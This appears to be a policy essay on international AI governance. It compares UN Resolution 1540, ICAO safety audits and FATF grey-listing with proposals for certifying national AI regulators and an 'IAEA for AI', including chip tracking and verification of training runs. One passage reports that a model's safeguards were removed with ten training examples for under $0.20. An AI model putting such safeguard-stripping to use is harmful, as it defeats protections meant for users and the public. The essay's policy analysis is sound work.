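A government that lacks the money or skill to comply can ask the 1540 committee for help, for example with drafting an export law or training border guards. The committee publishes a summary of the request and forwards the request to states and international organisations that have offered assistance. Any that are interested deal directly with the government that asked.

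The committee has no aid budget of its own and cannot require anyone to answer a request for help. Donors choose the projects and countries they prefer, so a vague request, or one from a country that no donor cares much about, may get no answer. A poor state that gets no help must still meet its obligations under the resolution. In 2016 the Council urged the committee to be more active in matching requests with offers, which suggests that circulating them was not enough.

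The biological convention has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its support unit runs a database where states can request or offer help, and Cuba, Britain and the United States have offered help with the yearly reports. Most of the money comes from a few donors. According to UNODA, the European Union has given more than €14 million since 2006, mostly to build capacity in developing countries.

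The Global Partnership, a group of donor governments, pays for a four-year project in Africa. The project began after several African members of the convention told UNODA that they needed help to carry it out at home. Comoros joined the convention in February 2025, and by July it had held a workshop on its new duties and on how to write a yearly report. A very small government needs this kind of early help, but a workshop doesn't provide the staff to do the work afterwards.

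### Who gave the Council the right to legislate?

States normally choose which treaties to join, but Resolution 1540 imposed permanent, general duties on all of them by a vote of 15 governments. Several states objected before the vote. India argued that the Security Council was taking on a legislative role that the UN Charter had not given it. Pakistan, then a Council member, questioned whether such an unrepresentative body should make laws for the world, but voted for the final text. The five permanent members all had nuclear weapons and could veto any rule they did not want applied to themselves.

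The sponsors replied that the danger was urgent. Negotiating a treaty would have taken years, and the states most useful to smugglers might never have joined. The Council had set a precedent in 2001, when it ordered all states to act against the financing of terrorism. It also held an open debate on Resolution 1540, in which dozens of states outside the Council spoke. The resolution let each government choose its own laws and protected existing treaty rights.

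States' later conduct gives the reply some support. Most states, including many that had been critical, reported to the committee. At their 2016 conference, the biological convention's members also acknowledged that the resolution placed obligations on all states and was consistent with their treaty (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2024). But a government can accept a rule because it has no practical alternative. The objection about unequal burdens also remains, because the states that wrote the rule already had export-control offices and border agencies, while many others had to create them.

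### Scoring oneself and being scored

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, allow a rough comparison between self-reporting and outside review. They require governments to be able to detect, report and respond to dangerous outbreaks, and each government scores its own abilities every year, including laboratory testing and disease surveillance. Since 2016 a government can also invite a *joint external evaluation*, in which foreign experts review the evidence and agree on scores with local officials. Comparisons have generally found that governments rate themselves higher than these joint teams do. Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions, and some probably comes from officials who overrate their own system because they have never seen a stronger one. Governments' own scores are therefore a poor basis for deciding who needs help, although the gap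 does not prove that governments lie. Because outside evaluation is voluntary, the governments with the most to hide can decline it.

### AI arrangements that rely on self-reporting

Much current oversight of AI works like the biological convention's yearly reports, except that many of the AI reports come from companies. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments started in 2023, developers can answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish their own frameworks for handling severe risks. Neither arrangement has inspectors who can check a company's account against its models.

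Anyone can read these reports, which is an advantage over the biological ones. A researcher can compare a company's promises with its released products, and journalists can ask about any differences. Outsiders learn less about unreleased models, because they have little to compare with the company's account.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is closer to a duty on states. Its members must adopt measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI, and report on what they have done. The convention has no inspectorate, so a state could file a satisfactory report on its laws without anyone finding out whether its regulator can test a model.

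No AI arrangement yet resembles Resolution 1540. The Security Council could order every state to register large computing clusters and to criminalise helping non-state groups misuse AI, without waiting years for a treaty. The example state could probably pass such a law with a model text and a visiting lawyer. Its five regulators would then have to ask for help with the technical work and wait for a donor with evaluators to spare. The United States and China could each veto any resolution that placed serious limits on their own developers.

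## Certifying national regulators: the proposed International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would examine how each state regulates its own AI industry and certify the states that met a common standard. Certified states would then restrict trade in AI with the rest, so a state without such regulation could lose access to chips, models and export markets. The committee behind Resolution 1540 keeps a table of each state's laws, but a state with nothing to enter loses very little. The chemical weapons treaty also limits trade, but only with non-members, whereas a state could lose an IAIO certificate at any time.

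The plan covers only civilian AI. Its twelve co-authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, expected arms control to take longer, so they left out systems that governments build for military or intelligence use. They borrowed from the international systems for regulating aviation and shipping and for combating money laundering.

### From licences to trade limits

Each state would first pass a law requiring licences for three groups. Developers would need a licence to train or release a model above a compute threshold, which Trager and colleagues suggested setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to describe the data, training method and hardware in advance, and evaluate the model's risks or have an outside party do so. Companies that used large amounts of compute for training would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Operators of data centres with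 more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence too, and would have to account for the chips they bought, protect models from theft, report customers who were training frontier models and turn away unlicensed ones.

The suggested threshold was low even then. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the threshold. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the number as algorithms improved.

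IAIO auditors would then check whether each state had adopted the standards in law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. They would not normally inspect the developers. An inspector who learned enough about a frontier model to judge its safety would probably also learn how the company had built it, so Trager and colleagues wanted the home regulator to act as a "firewall". They also thought national regulators would respond to violations faster than a body like the IAEA, which has to refer serious cases to the Security Council.

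Certified states would enforce the standards through trade. They could refuse AI products unless every state in the supply chain was certified, and stop exporting specialised chips and models to uncertified states. The IAIO could also make these restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this rule a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large markets left, the other members might drop the rule too.

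Import limits would be hard to apply because a customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model was used in designing a shipment of pumps. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect export controls to adapt.

They also cite the treaty review by Hoffman and colleagues in support of trade penalties, but the success of trade and finance treaties does not show that such penalties would make a safety treaty work. International rules on aviation and money laundering are a closer comparison.

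### What aviation auditors find

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024, as ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains. The questions cover eight elements of oversight, and the score is a simple percentage:

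effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 420 satisfactory answers to 600 applicable questions scores 70%. The world average reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO. The target for every state was 75% by 2024 and 85% by 2026.

The table gives regional averages at the end of 2024 for four of the eight elements, in per cent.

| Region | Aviation law | Qualified staff | Continuing inspection | Resolving safety problems |
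|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5 | 67.3 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| Middle East | 83.7 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| South America | 78.3 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 74.5 | 64.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0 | 57.1 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Eastern and southern Africa | 73.5 | 59.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| Western and central Africa | 82.6 | 61.0 | 48.5 | 35.7 |
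| World | 78.3 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 57.1 |

Western and central African states have aviation laws almost as complete as Europe's, but they score about half as high as Europe at resolving the problems they find. Over the previous decade, their average score for law rose by 15 points and their score for resolving problems rose by seven. A certificate based mainly on legislation would therefore have missed most of their shortcomings.

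Some African states have done much better than the average. Nigeria's overall score rose from 70% to a preliminary 91% in its latest audit, and Côte d'Ivoire scored 94%, according to *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), a presentation by Africa's civil aviation commission, AFCAC. Across the continent, *significant safety concerns*, ICAO's term for the most serious failures of oversight, fell from 15 in 2012 to three in 2025.

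How closely the scores track safety is less clear. Africa has low scores and the highest accident rate of any region, at 7.86 per million flights in 2025 against 1.32 worldwide, according to airline industry figures in BusinessDay. But the Asia-Pacific region has scored below the world average every year since 2017 while having fewer accidents per departure, according to RASG-APAC's *Annual Safety Report 2025* (2025). Safety depends on the aircraft, the airlines and the weather as well as the regulator.

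Scores also go out of date. Between 2014 and 2024, 50 repeat audits raised a state's score, by an average of 21 points, and 39 lowered it, by an average of 15. Yet ICAO carried out only 20 audits and other checks in 2025, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026), and states postponed seven more. At that pace, reaching every member once would take almost ten years. Six states, including Somalia, Kiribati and Tuvalu, had never had an audit by the end of 2024. AI regulators would need checking much more often, because the models they oversee change within months.

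### Limits on airlines from failing states

ICAO publishes its findings but can't ground a state's airlines. Other governments decide what to do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a foreign regulator meets ICAO standards. If the regulator fails, the airlines it oversees generally cannot start or expand services to the United States, though those already flying there can usually keep their existing flights.

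The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023. In the meantime, Mexican airlines could not add US routes, while their American competitors could. This gave the Mexican government a strong reason to improve its regulator, but it also penalised airlines that had done nothing wrong. Withholding an AI certificate from a badly regulated state would likewise penalise its careful developers. The FAA's ratings put little pressure on countries whose airlines have no plans to fly to the United States.

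Some states that fail to meet ICAO's standards get help as well as pressure. After ICAO found a significant safety concern in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its inspectors on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the concern. Such help does not reach every problem. In 2025 ICAO's auditors recorded 2,862 new deficiencies worldwide and closed 985.

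### Small states that share inspectors

A country with three airliners can't easily employ a specialist in every branch of aviation safety. ICAO advises such states to consider delegating work to a *regional safety oversight organisation*, which employs inspectors on behalf of several governments. The East African Community has one, as do groups of states in Central America, West Africa and the Pacific.

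States can delegate safety oversight to a regional body, but each remains legally responsible for safety and needs enough staff of its own to deal with that body and act on its findings. Several small Pacific states, including Nauru, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, belong to the Pacific Aviation Safety Office and still have some of the lowest audit scores in their region. Sharing inspectors has not been enough, though their scores might have been even lower without it.

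Regional bodies also need to be assessed. After some pilots before the Covid-19 pandemic, ICAO completed the first assessment under its current programme in October 2024, of the East African body. The assessments are voluntary, and the organisation under review pays for them. ICAO plans to simplify its fees so that more organisations can take part.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has about 40 members, but a network of regional bodies extends its standards to more than 200 countries and territories. In a *mutual evaluation*, experts from other governments read a country's laws and visit the country. They separately rate its compliance with 40 recommendations, mostly about laws and institutions, and how well it achieves 11 outcomes, such as investigating money laundering and confiscating the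 proceeds.

The latest round of evaluations began with Belgium and Malaysia. Each country receives a list of key actions to complete within three years, according to NUP (2026), a policy brief from a university in Cyprus.

FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on its *grey list*, a public list of places under increased monitoring. These countries agree to an action plan, and a group of experts reviews their progress. Many banks and investors treat listed countries as riskier, although FATF does not order banks to avoid them. In an IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, or $760 million for a country with a GDP of $10 billion. The true figure is uncertain, because investors may already have been leaving some of these countries for other reasons, but even half that loss would greatly exceed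 the cost of a competent regulator.

A lack of capacity explains some listings but not all. According to Hello Banker (2025), a banking blog, the grey list had 24 jurisdictions just before October 2025. Nine of them, including South Sudan, Haiti and Yemen, were on the UN's list of least developed countries. The grey list also included Monaco, Bulgaria and the British Virgin Islands.

Malta joined the list in 2021, although a review that year had given it no "non-compliant" or "partially compliant" ratings, according to BusinessNow.mt. FATF wanted Malta to make more use of its existing laws, particularly against tax crime and false information about who owned companies. Malta was an EU member with a large financial industry, so a shortage of money is not a convincing explanation.

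Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left the list in October 2025 after completing their action plans. Two of them are least developed countries, which suggests that even a very poor government can meet the standard with enough pressure and guidance. Leaving the list does not show that the effort was the best use of their few trained officials.

On 17 October 2024 FATF changed its criteria for prioritising countries for review, to "relieve pressures on least developed countries" (FATF 2024). It now gives priority to its own members, most high-income countries and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It will not give priority to a least developed country unless it agrees that the country poses a significant risk. Such a country could then have two years to make progress before FATF decides whether to list it. FATF expects the change to halve the number of low-capacity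 countries it lists.

Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, argued that FATF should also hold international financial centres to higher standards (quoted in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024)). Otherwise the reform would take poor states off the list without doing more about the rich ones that handle most of the illicit money.

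### The example state applies for a certificate

The example state has no frontier developer, but its data centre holds far more than 1,000 chips. The state would need a law on data-centre licences and, to meet the full standard, laws on developers and models. A visiting lawyer with a model text could draft these in a few months. The state would then have to show that its five regulators could enforce them.

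Suppose the IAIO used ICAO's scoring method with 60 questions. These invented results compare how the state performs alone and after joining a regional body.

| Element | Questions | Satisfactory, alone | Satisfactory, with regional inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Staff and training | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Licensing | 15 | 7 | 13 |
| Continuing inspection | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Resolving problems | 5 | 1 | 1 |
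| Total | 60 | 31 (52%) | 49 (82%) |

Regional inspectors could read the operator's logs, test its security and check its chip purchases against the exporter's records. Only the state could fine the operator or withdraw its licence, and the data centre may be the state's largest taxpayer. With a pass mark of 75%, the state would get its certificate while leaving most known problems unresolved, so the IAIO should require a minimum score on each element as well as overall.

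Trager and colleagues also proposed that the IAIO itself monitor companies for any state that asked, while the state kept the power to punish them. They expected this to cost less than dozens of separate agencies. A regional body might know local conditions better, but there are hardly enough AI evaluators to staff one central body, let alone five regional ones. If either kind of body charged its full costs, as ICAO does when it reviews regional bodies, the states that most needed the service might be unable to afford it.

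If the IAIO refused to certify the state, companies could not sell models trained in the data centre to certified markets. The operator could not import new chips, and its existing ones would soon be obsolete. Customers would probably move their training elsewhere, and the state would lose much of the tax revenue. If certified states also withheld their models, the state's hospitals and businesses would lose access to them. The data centre's owner would have good reason to help the government gain certification, perhaps by offering to pay for the regulator, which would make the regulator less independent.

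### Poor states, paper compliance and leading states that refuse

The penalties could fall hardest on countries that contribute little to the danger. A state with no data centre poses almost no risk from training, but could still lose access to foreign models because it had not passed a licensing law. Trager and colleagues reply that developing states could take part at low cost if the IAIO monitored companies for them. This addresses the shortage of evaluators, but not the legislative delays that occur when parliaments have other priorities, as happened with many of the laws that the chemical treaty requires.

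FATF's reform suggests that it would be better to exempt states with little to regulate. The exemption would have to depend on a state's chips rather than its national income, or developers would have a reason to build in the poorest countries. A state could qualify until someone applied for a permit to build its first large data centre, so the example state would not qualify. The revised small quantities protocol similarly excludes a state that decides to build a nuclear facility.

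Certification can also reward paperwork. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, identify two common ways certification schemes fail: organisations display the certificate without doing what it certifies, or the scheme does not achieve its purpose. Trager and colleagues want auditors to assess outcomes, as FATF does, and Malta's listing shows that a country with good laws can still be listed. They also cite FATF figures showing that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. These figures are weaker evidence because they mostly measure laws, and Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

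An AI auditor could ask a regulator to trace one shipment of chips from the port to the server rack, or to show what it did after its last incident report. Those tests are harder to pass with documents alone, although the second would not work for a regulator that had never received an incident report.

Leading states might refuse to be audited. Certification would be less intrusive than foreign inspection of their laboratories, which is one of the proposal's main attractions. But an auditor would need to see some of a regulator's files to judge whether it enforces its rules, and those files would contain confidential information from companies. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's precautions for handling national intelligence, such as briefing only the director general and a few staff, but they doubt that this would persuade states to share everything.

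If the United States refused, certified states would have to stop importing AI from the country with about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Most would probably make an exception. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, and the suspension was still in place in October 2025 (FATF 2025), but Russia was not on the grey list then. Trade limits would work best against states like the example state and least well against the states where companies build the most dangerous models.

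Leading states could still have reasons to join. Their companies want to sell abroad, and their governments want assurance that rivals are regulating too. The IAIO's board could also reserve seats for leading states, as the IAEA's does. These incentives might be enough if the European Union and several other large markets acted together, but a coalition of small states could not provide them.

### After 2023

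*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggested that a few major states could begin and let trade draw in others. The full proposal called for governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, noting that 52 governments had negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944.

By December 2026 no group of governments had created an IAIO, and no international body certified national AI regulators. The closest arrangement in force is probably the EU's AI Act, which sets conditions for selling AI in a large market. But the Act applies those conditions to each company, so a developer that meets them can sell there even if its home state has a poor regulator, and that state has less reason to improve.

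Belfield's 2024 version kept the certification of national regulators but assigned it to an agency modelled on the IAEA. States without a certified system would be unable to import advanced chips. This import ban is easier to enforce than one on products made with AI, because chips are physical objects that customs officers can see.

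## Proposals for an AI agency on the nuclear model

Belfield's proposed ban on chip imports is one of the proposals called an "IAEA for AI". The phrase spread in 2023, when the UN secretary-general, several companies and many academics suggested such a body, though they did not all mean the same thing by it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, writes that these proposals usually call for safe development, monitored safety standards, and wider sharing of AI's benefits.

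The mildest version of the agency would only write standards. A French government commission recommended a World AI Organisation to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. Other versions would send inspectors into data centres. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* describes an agency that knows where the largest data centres are, checks that chips are not going missing and that model weights are not being smuggled out on a thumb drive, and audits the models against agreed standards. The most demanding versions, including Belfield's, tie inspection to the supply of chips, so that a state outside the system cannot buy the best hardware.

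### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same three tasks as the nuclear agency: setting standards, monitoring compliance and spreading the technology's benefits. This agency would monitor companies and computing clusters directly, and might inspect them itself, whereas the IAIO would certify governments. Belfield treats this difference as a matter of degree.

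The agency would grow in five stages:

1. Government AI safety institutes test new frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and agree on methods.
3. Governments turn those methods into common standards at international AI summits.
4. The agency compares what companies publish with what they promised, and tries out remote monitoring of chips.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres and examine chips or racks at random, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring features.

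Inspection comes last because governments find it hardest to accept. The IAEA had existed for about thirteen years before its members agreed on the model text for today's inspections.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would do for AI what the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear material. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency found compliant. They would begin with a registry of chips, then audit the sellers, then require security features inside the chips, and only then cut off states that had not joined. The ban would put pressure on those states because chips become outdated within a few years, so a government could not rely on a stockpile for long. Most of the electronics trade would be unaffected, since the restricted chips are less than 1% of high-end chips.

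Belfield's main worry is a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. The agreement suits that problem well but is less suited to dealing with China. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, and its members could inspect one another but not China, the rival they worry about most. China also has its own chip designers, including Huawei, whose products the agreement would not cover.

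The plan also assumes that American export controls will last and serve security, but they have been unsteady recently. Gomes (2026) recounts in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the US government announced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, with caps on computing power for each country, and withdrew it in May. That August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Other states may reasonably doubt that the US is acting for everyone's safety if it sells exemptions from its controls.

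### Four things an inspector has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and the existing research to work out how states could check rules on large-scale AI, by which they mean thousands of chips running for months. They break the job into four questions:

1. Did the company really do what it declared, such as training this model on this data?
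2. Does the declared model or data obey the rules?
3. Is anyone using a known data centre for undeclared work?
4. Is there a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

A violator has to evade only one of these checks. If inspectors had a 90% chance of spotting a false declaration but a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a careful violator would build a hidden cluster, and inspectors would catch it only about 20% of the time.

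The table combines Baker and colleagues' judgements with Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how soon each tool could be ready, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Method | Who needs the skill | How ready |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | Chip makers and sellers; the agency audits them | Under a year for a registry; chips already sold are harder to trace |
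| Counting chips on site | The agency; the host state only gives access | Under a year |
| Monitoring of entrances | The agency, with the operator's help | Under two years |
| Satellite images | The agency, or states with good analysts | Now, but unable to tell AI data centres from others |
| Location checks by the chips | Chip designers; the agency runs the servers | Two to four years |
| Checks on what chips are doing | The agency and chip designers | Mostly years of research away |
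| Interviews and whistleblowers | The agency; the host state must protect witnesses | Now, with uncertain reliability |

The host state needs little technical skill for any of these methods, but it has to grant access and pass laws. This differs sharply from a model in which the agency certifies national regulators. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups the methods by whose cooperation they need. Some work with little or no access, some require the suspected state's permission, and some depend on rules about hardware. A small state mainly controls whether to permit the second kind.

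Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent with a government's resources, willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Tools that would fail against such an opponent might still be good enough against a commercial operator in a small country.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking AI chips over searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. But cutting-edge AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, and sellers could update the record at every sale.

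The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for monitoring factory gates. Under it, American inspectors checked every truck that left a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026).

Chips already in use are the weak point. Companies have sold millions of them without any central record, and some have been diverted. Gomes cites a smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the network used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

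Future chips could help report their own location. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds is at most 500 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A cheat can delay a reply to make a chip look more distant but can't make it look closer. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another machine. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips protect the key well enough against a skilled government.

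Satellite images are more of a supplement, useful mainly for identifying sites for inspectors to visit. Scher and Thiergart think a search for buildings might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. A government could hide a data centre underground or under water, but Baker and colleagues point out that it would have to hire specialist builders, any of whom might reveal the project.

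### Finding out what the chips are doing

Verifying training runs is the hardest part, because the evidence is the company's most valuable property. In one approach, the company declares a training run and hands over what is needed to rerun a few randomly chosen segments on a trusted cluster, which checks whether the results match. The agency would control the cluster's hardware, while the company would control what information left the building. Nobody has built a cluster of this kind that rival states trust, and a clever company might fake the records of a run that never took place.

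Sensors could measure how much power the chips draw, or devices called network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips. If the declared work accounted for only half the power used, inspectors would ask what used the rest. These devices could be added to existing chips, but precise coverage might require one for almost every chip, and the results would still have a margin of error.

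Security features inside the chips would reveal the most. They could sign a record of each job, or run a test on a model and release only the result. The UK's AI institute has tried confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken comparable security features. If existing chips were not secure enough, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

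A cruder method, which may be ready sooner, is to wire chips into small groups, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside it. A group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need something soon, although it would hamper legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods might get around it.

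An agency could also get evidence from the people who work on AI projects. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a forbidden project of that size would have many potential witnesses. The agency could meet staff regularly in private, ask narrow questions and pay rewards for true reports. Baker and colleagues consider this simple and quick to set up but can't say how well it would work against a government that picked a small, loyal team. AI systems now write much of the leading companies' code, which reduces the number of people who would have to keep a project secret.

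Finally, national intelligence agencies would look for violations anyway. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. For example, a third country might trust the United States to catch China cheating, and China to catch the United States. That works while the two are rivals, but not if they agree to overlook each other's violations. Intelligence can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States went to war over Iraqi weapons programmes, although IAEA inspectors had reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. A small state therefore has more use for an independent inspectorate than a great power does.

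Both reviews are hopeful overall, provided research speeds up. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly finds workable approaches for some agreements and argues that work done now would lower their cost and the risk of exposing secrets. Detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons look much harder to verify.

### Which of the nuclear agency's tools carry over

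Most arguments over an "IAEA for AI" compare nuclear technology and AI in general terms. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a study for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Krawec (2026) instead examined 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to assess states. Krawec looked for an equivalent of each tool in model development and in computing power, then judged how technically complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need several governments, who would want to use it, and whether it could start within a year.

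Three IAEA tools show the range of Krawec's ratings. The most promising is a database of public information, which gathers news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard it. An independent research group could build the AI version without permission from any government or company. Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States can send the IAEA trade data beyond what they are required to report. AI companies already publish some safety information, but they can stop at any time. Krawec gives a low rating to the itemised inventory, in which a plant lists all its nuclear material. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of the hardware in each data centre.

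Krawec rates the chip inventory low because no organisation has the authority to demand it. Counting chips is technically easy, though, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start within a year. The ratings therefore show what people could do without an agency, and they should not count against founding one.

Krawec also recommends copying the IAEA's practice of checking declarations against inspections and public information, which an AI agency could do whatever tools it had. A public database would be more useful to a regulator with five staff than to the United States, which has its own analysts.

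### Control at the source

Supplier states could do much of the monitoring for other states. If exporters record where each advanced chip goes, an importing state only has to confirm that the chips arrived and are still there. The chip trade is unusually suited to this because it has so few suppliers. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

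Two existing groups show how suppliers can cooperate. Governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using technology it had imported for peaceful purposes. The group now has 48 members. Since 1992 its members have agreed to supply reactors and other specifically nuclear goods only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to states that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 members, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, including electronics. Its members agree on lists of goods and exchange some information about sales they refuse, but each government decides for itself what to export.

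The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a better model for Belfield's agreement than the Wassenaar Arrangement because it makes supply depend on inspection. Wassenaar already covers computer hardware, but it has no inspectors whose findings could decide a sale, and any member can block a change to its lists. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading chips, is not a member of either group or of the UN, so an AI agency would need a special arrangement with it, as the IAEA has for Taiwan's nuclear plants.

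Suppliers' clubs have a fairness problem. Buyers are bound by rules they had no vote on, and sellers can make exceptions for states they favour. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the rule that India's own nuclear test had inspired. *Who watches the watchers*, the hackathon study of arms-control agreements, proposes two criteria that apply well here: whether a regime's authority rests on consent, and whether a state can leave without losing everything. A country that depends on imported chips would be legally free to leave the Secure Chips Agreement, but it would lose its whole AI industry.

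Belfield accepts that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the agreement, but replies that American controls already apply worldwide and that the agreement would at least show states how to regain access. This is a good answer for states already under an embargo but a poor one for countries that can buy chips freely today.

Gomes, an adviser in the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that restriction may reduce safety as well as fairness, because states and companies that lose approved access turn to smuggled chips, foreign cloud services or models they can run unsupervised, and overseers see less than before. The smuggling case supports this. The argument mainly concerns limits on downloadable models, but it extends to hardware. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI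 tools, but the behaviour of office workers is weak evidence of what governments would do.

Gomes would keep controls on hardware but have bodies under the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur check chips in their own regions and settle disputes. Small countries would pool their experts, much as regional registries share out internet addresses, and development banks could pay for trials in public hospitals and schools. Importing states would have more say over the checks than under a suppliers' club, but still no say over who gets chips unless the suppliers gave up part of that power.

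### Copying, efficiency, expertise and enforcement

Critics object that anyone can copy AI software, unlike uranium, which is a physical material. Belfield replies that training a frontier model still requires enormous, visible equipment, so an agency could monitor training as the IAEA monitors enrichment. But monitoring training does not address models that developers have already published. Gomes compares model weights to strong encryption, which the United States tried and failed to keep from spreading in the 1990s. In one experiment Gomes cites, removing a model's safeguards took ten training examples and cost less than $0.20. An agency that monitors chips is therefore most useful before a model is released.

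Efficiency is a slower problem but perhaps a more serious one. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of its capacity, performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days:

chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, then after four years that capability would take 1/81 as much, or about 400 chips. An agency that started by monitoring a few dozen enormous sites would have to monitor thousands of ordinary ones. Faster chips would further reduce the number of chips needed.

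Baker and colleagues think no agency could hold back a given capability forever. They think an agency should instead watch the newest models so that governments can understand each danger and prepare defences before it spreads. I find this persuasive, but it makes the agency more like an early-warning system than like the IAEA, which still tries to stop countries from building nuclear weapons 80 years after their invention. This difference matters most to states that cannot build their own defences, since a warning is of little use to them unless others supply vaccines or software repairs.

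An inspector can weigh plutonium without being able to design a bomb, but Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that judging what an AI model can do requires skill comparable to the developer's, and perhaps to the model's. Tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

Part of the answer is to give inspectors easier tasks. They can count chips and confirm that a required test was run on the right model, even if they couldn't have designed the test themselves. For harder tasks, Brundage hopes for AI auditors, and Baker and colleagues note that an AI auditor's memory, unlike a human's, can be wiped of company secrets afterwards. AI auditing looks more practical in 2026 than it did when they wrote, because AI agents now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. However, the best auditor would probably be a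 model made by one of the inspected companies, and a rival government would have good reason to distrust it.

The IAEA detected many of Iran's violations, and the facts were largely agreed, yet the dispute still ended in bombing. Brundage, who supports an AI agency, concludes that such an agency could not by itself settle a conflict with a state that rejects the rules. Wasil reaches a similar view because major powers have abandoned agreements or shielded their partners, and argues that AI agreements should aim to give safety research more time rather than to last forever.

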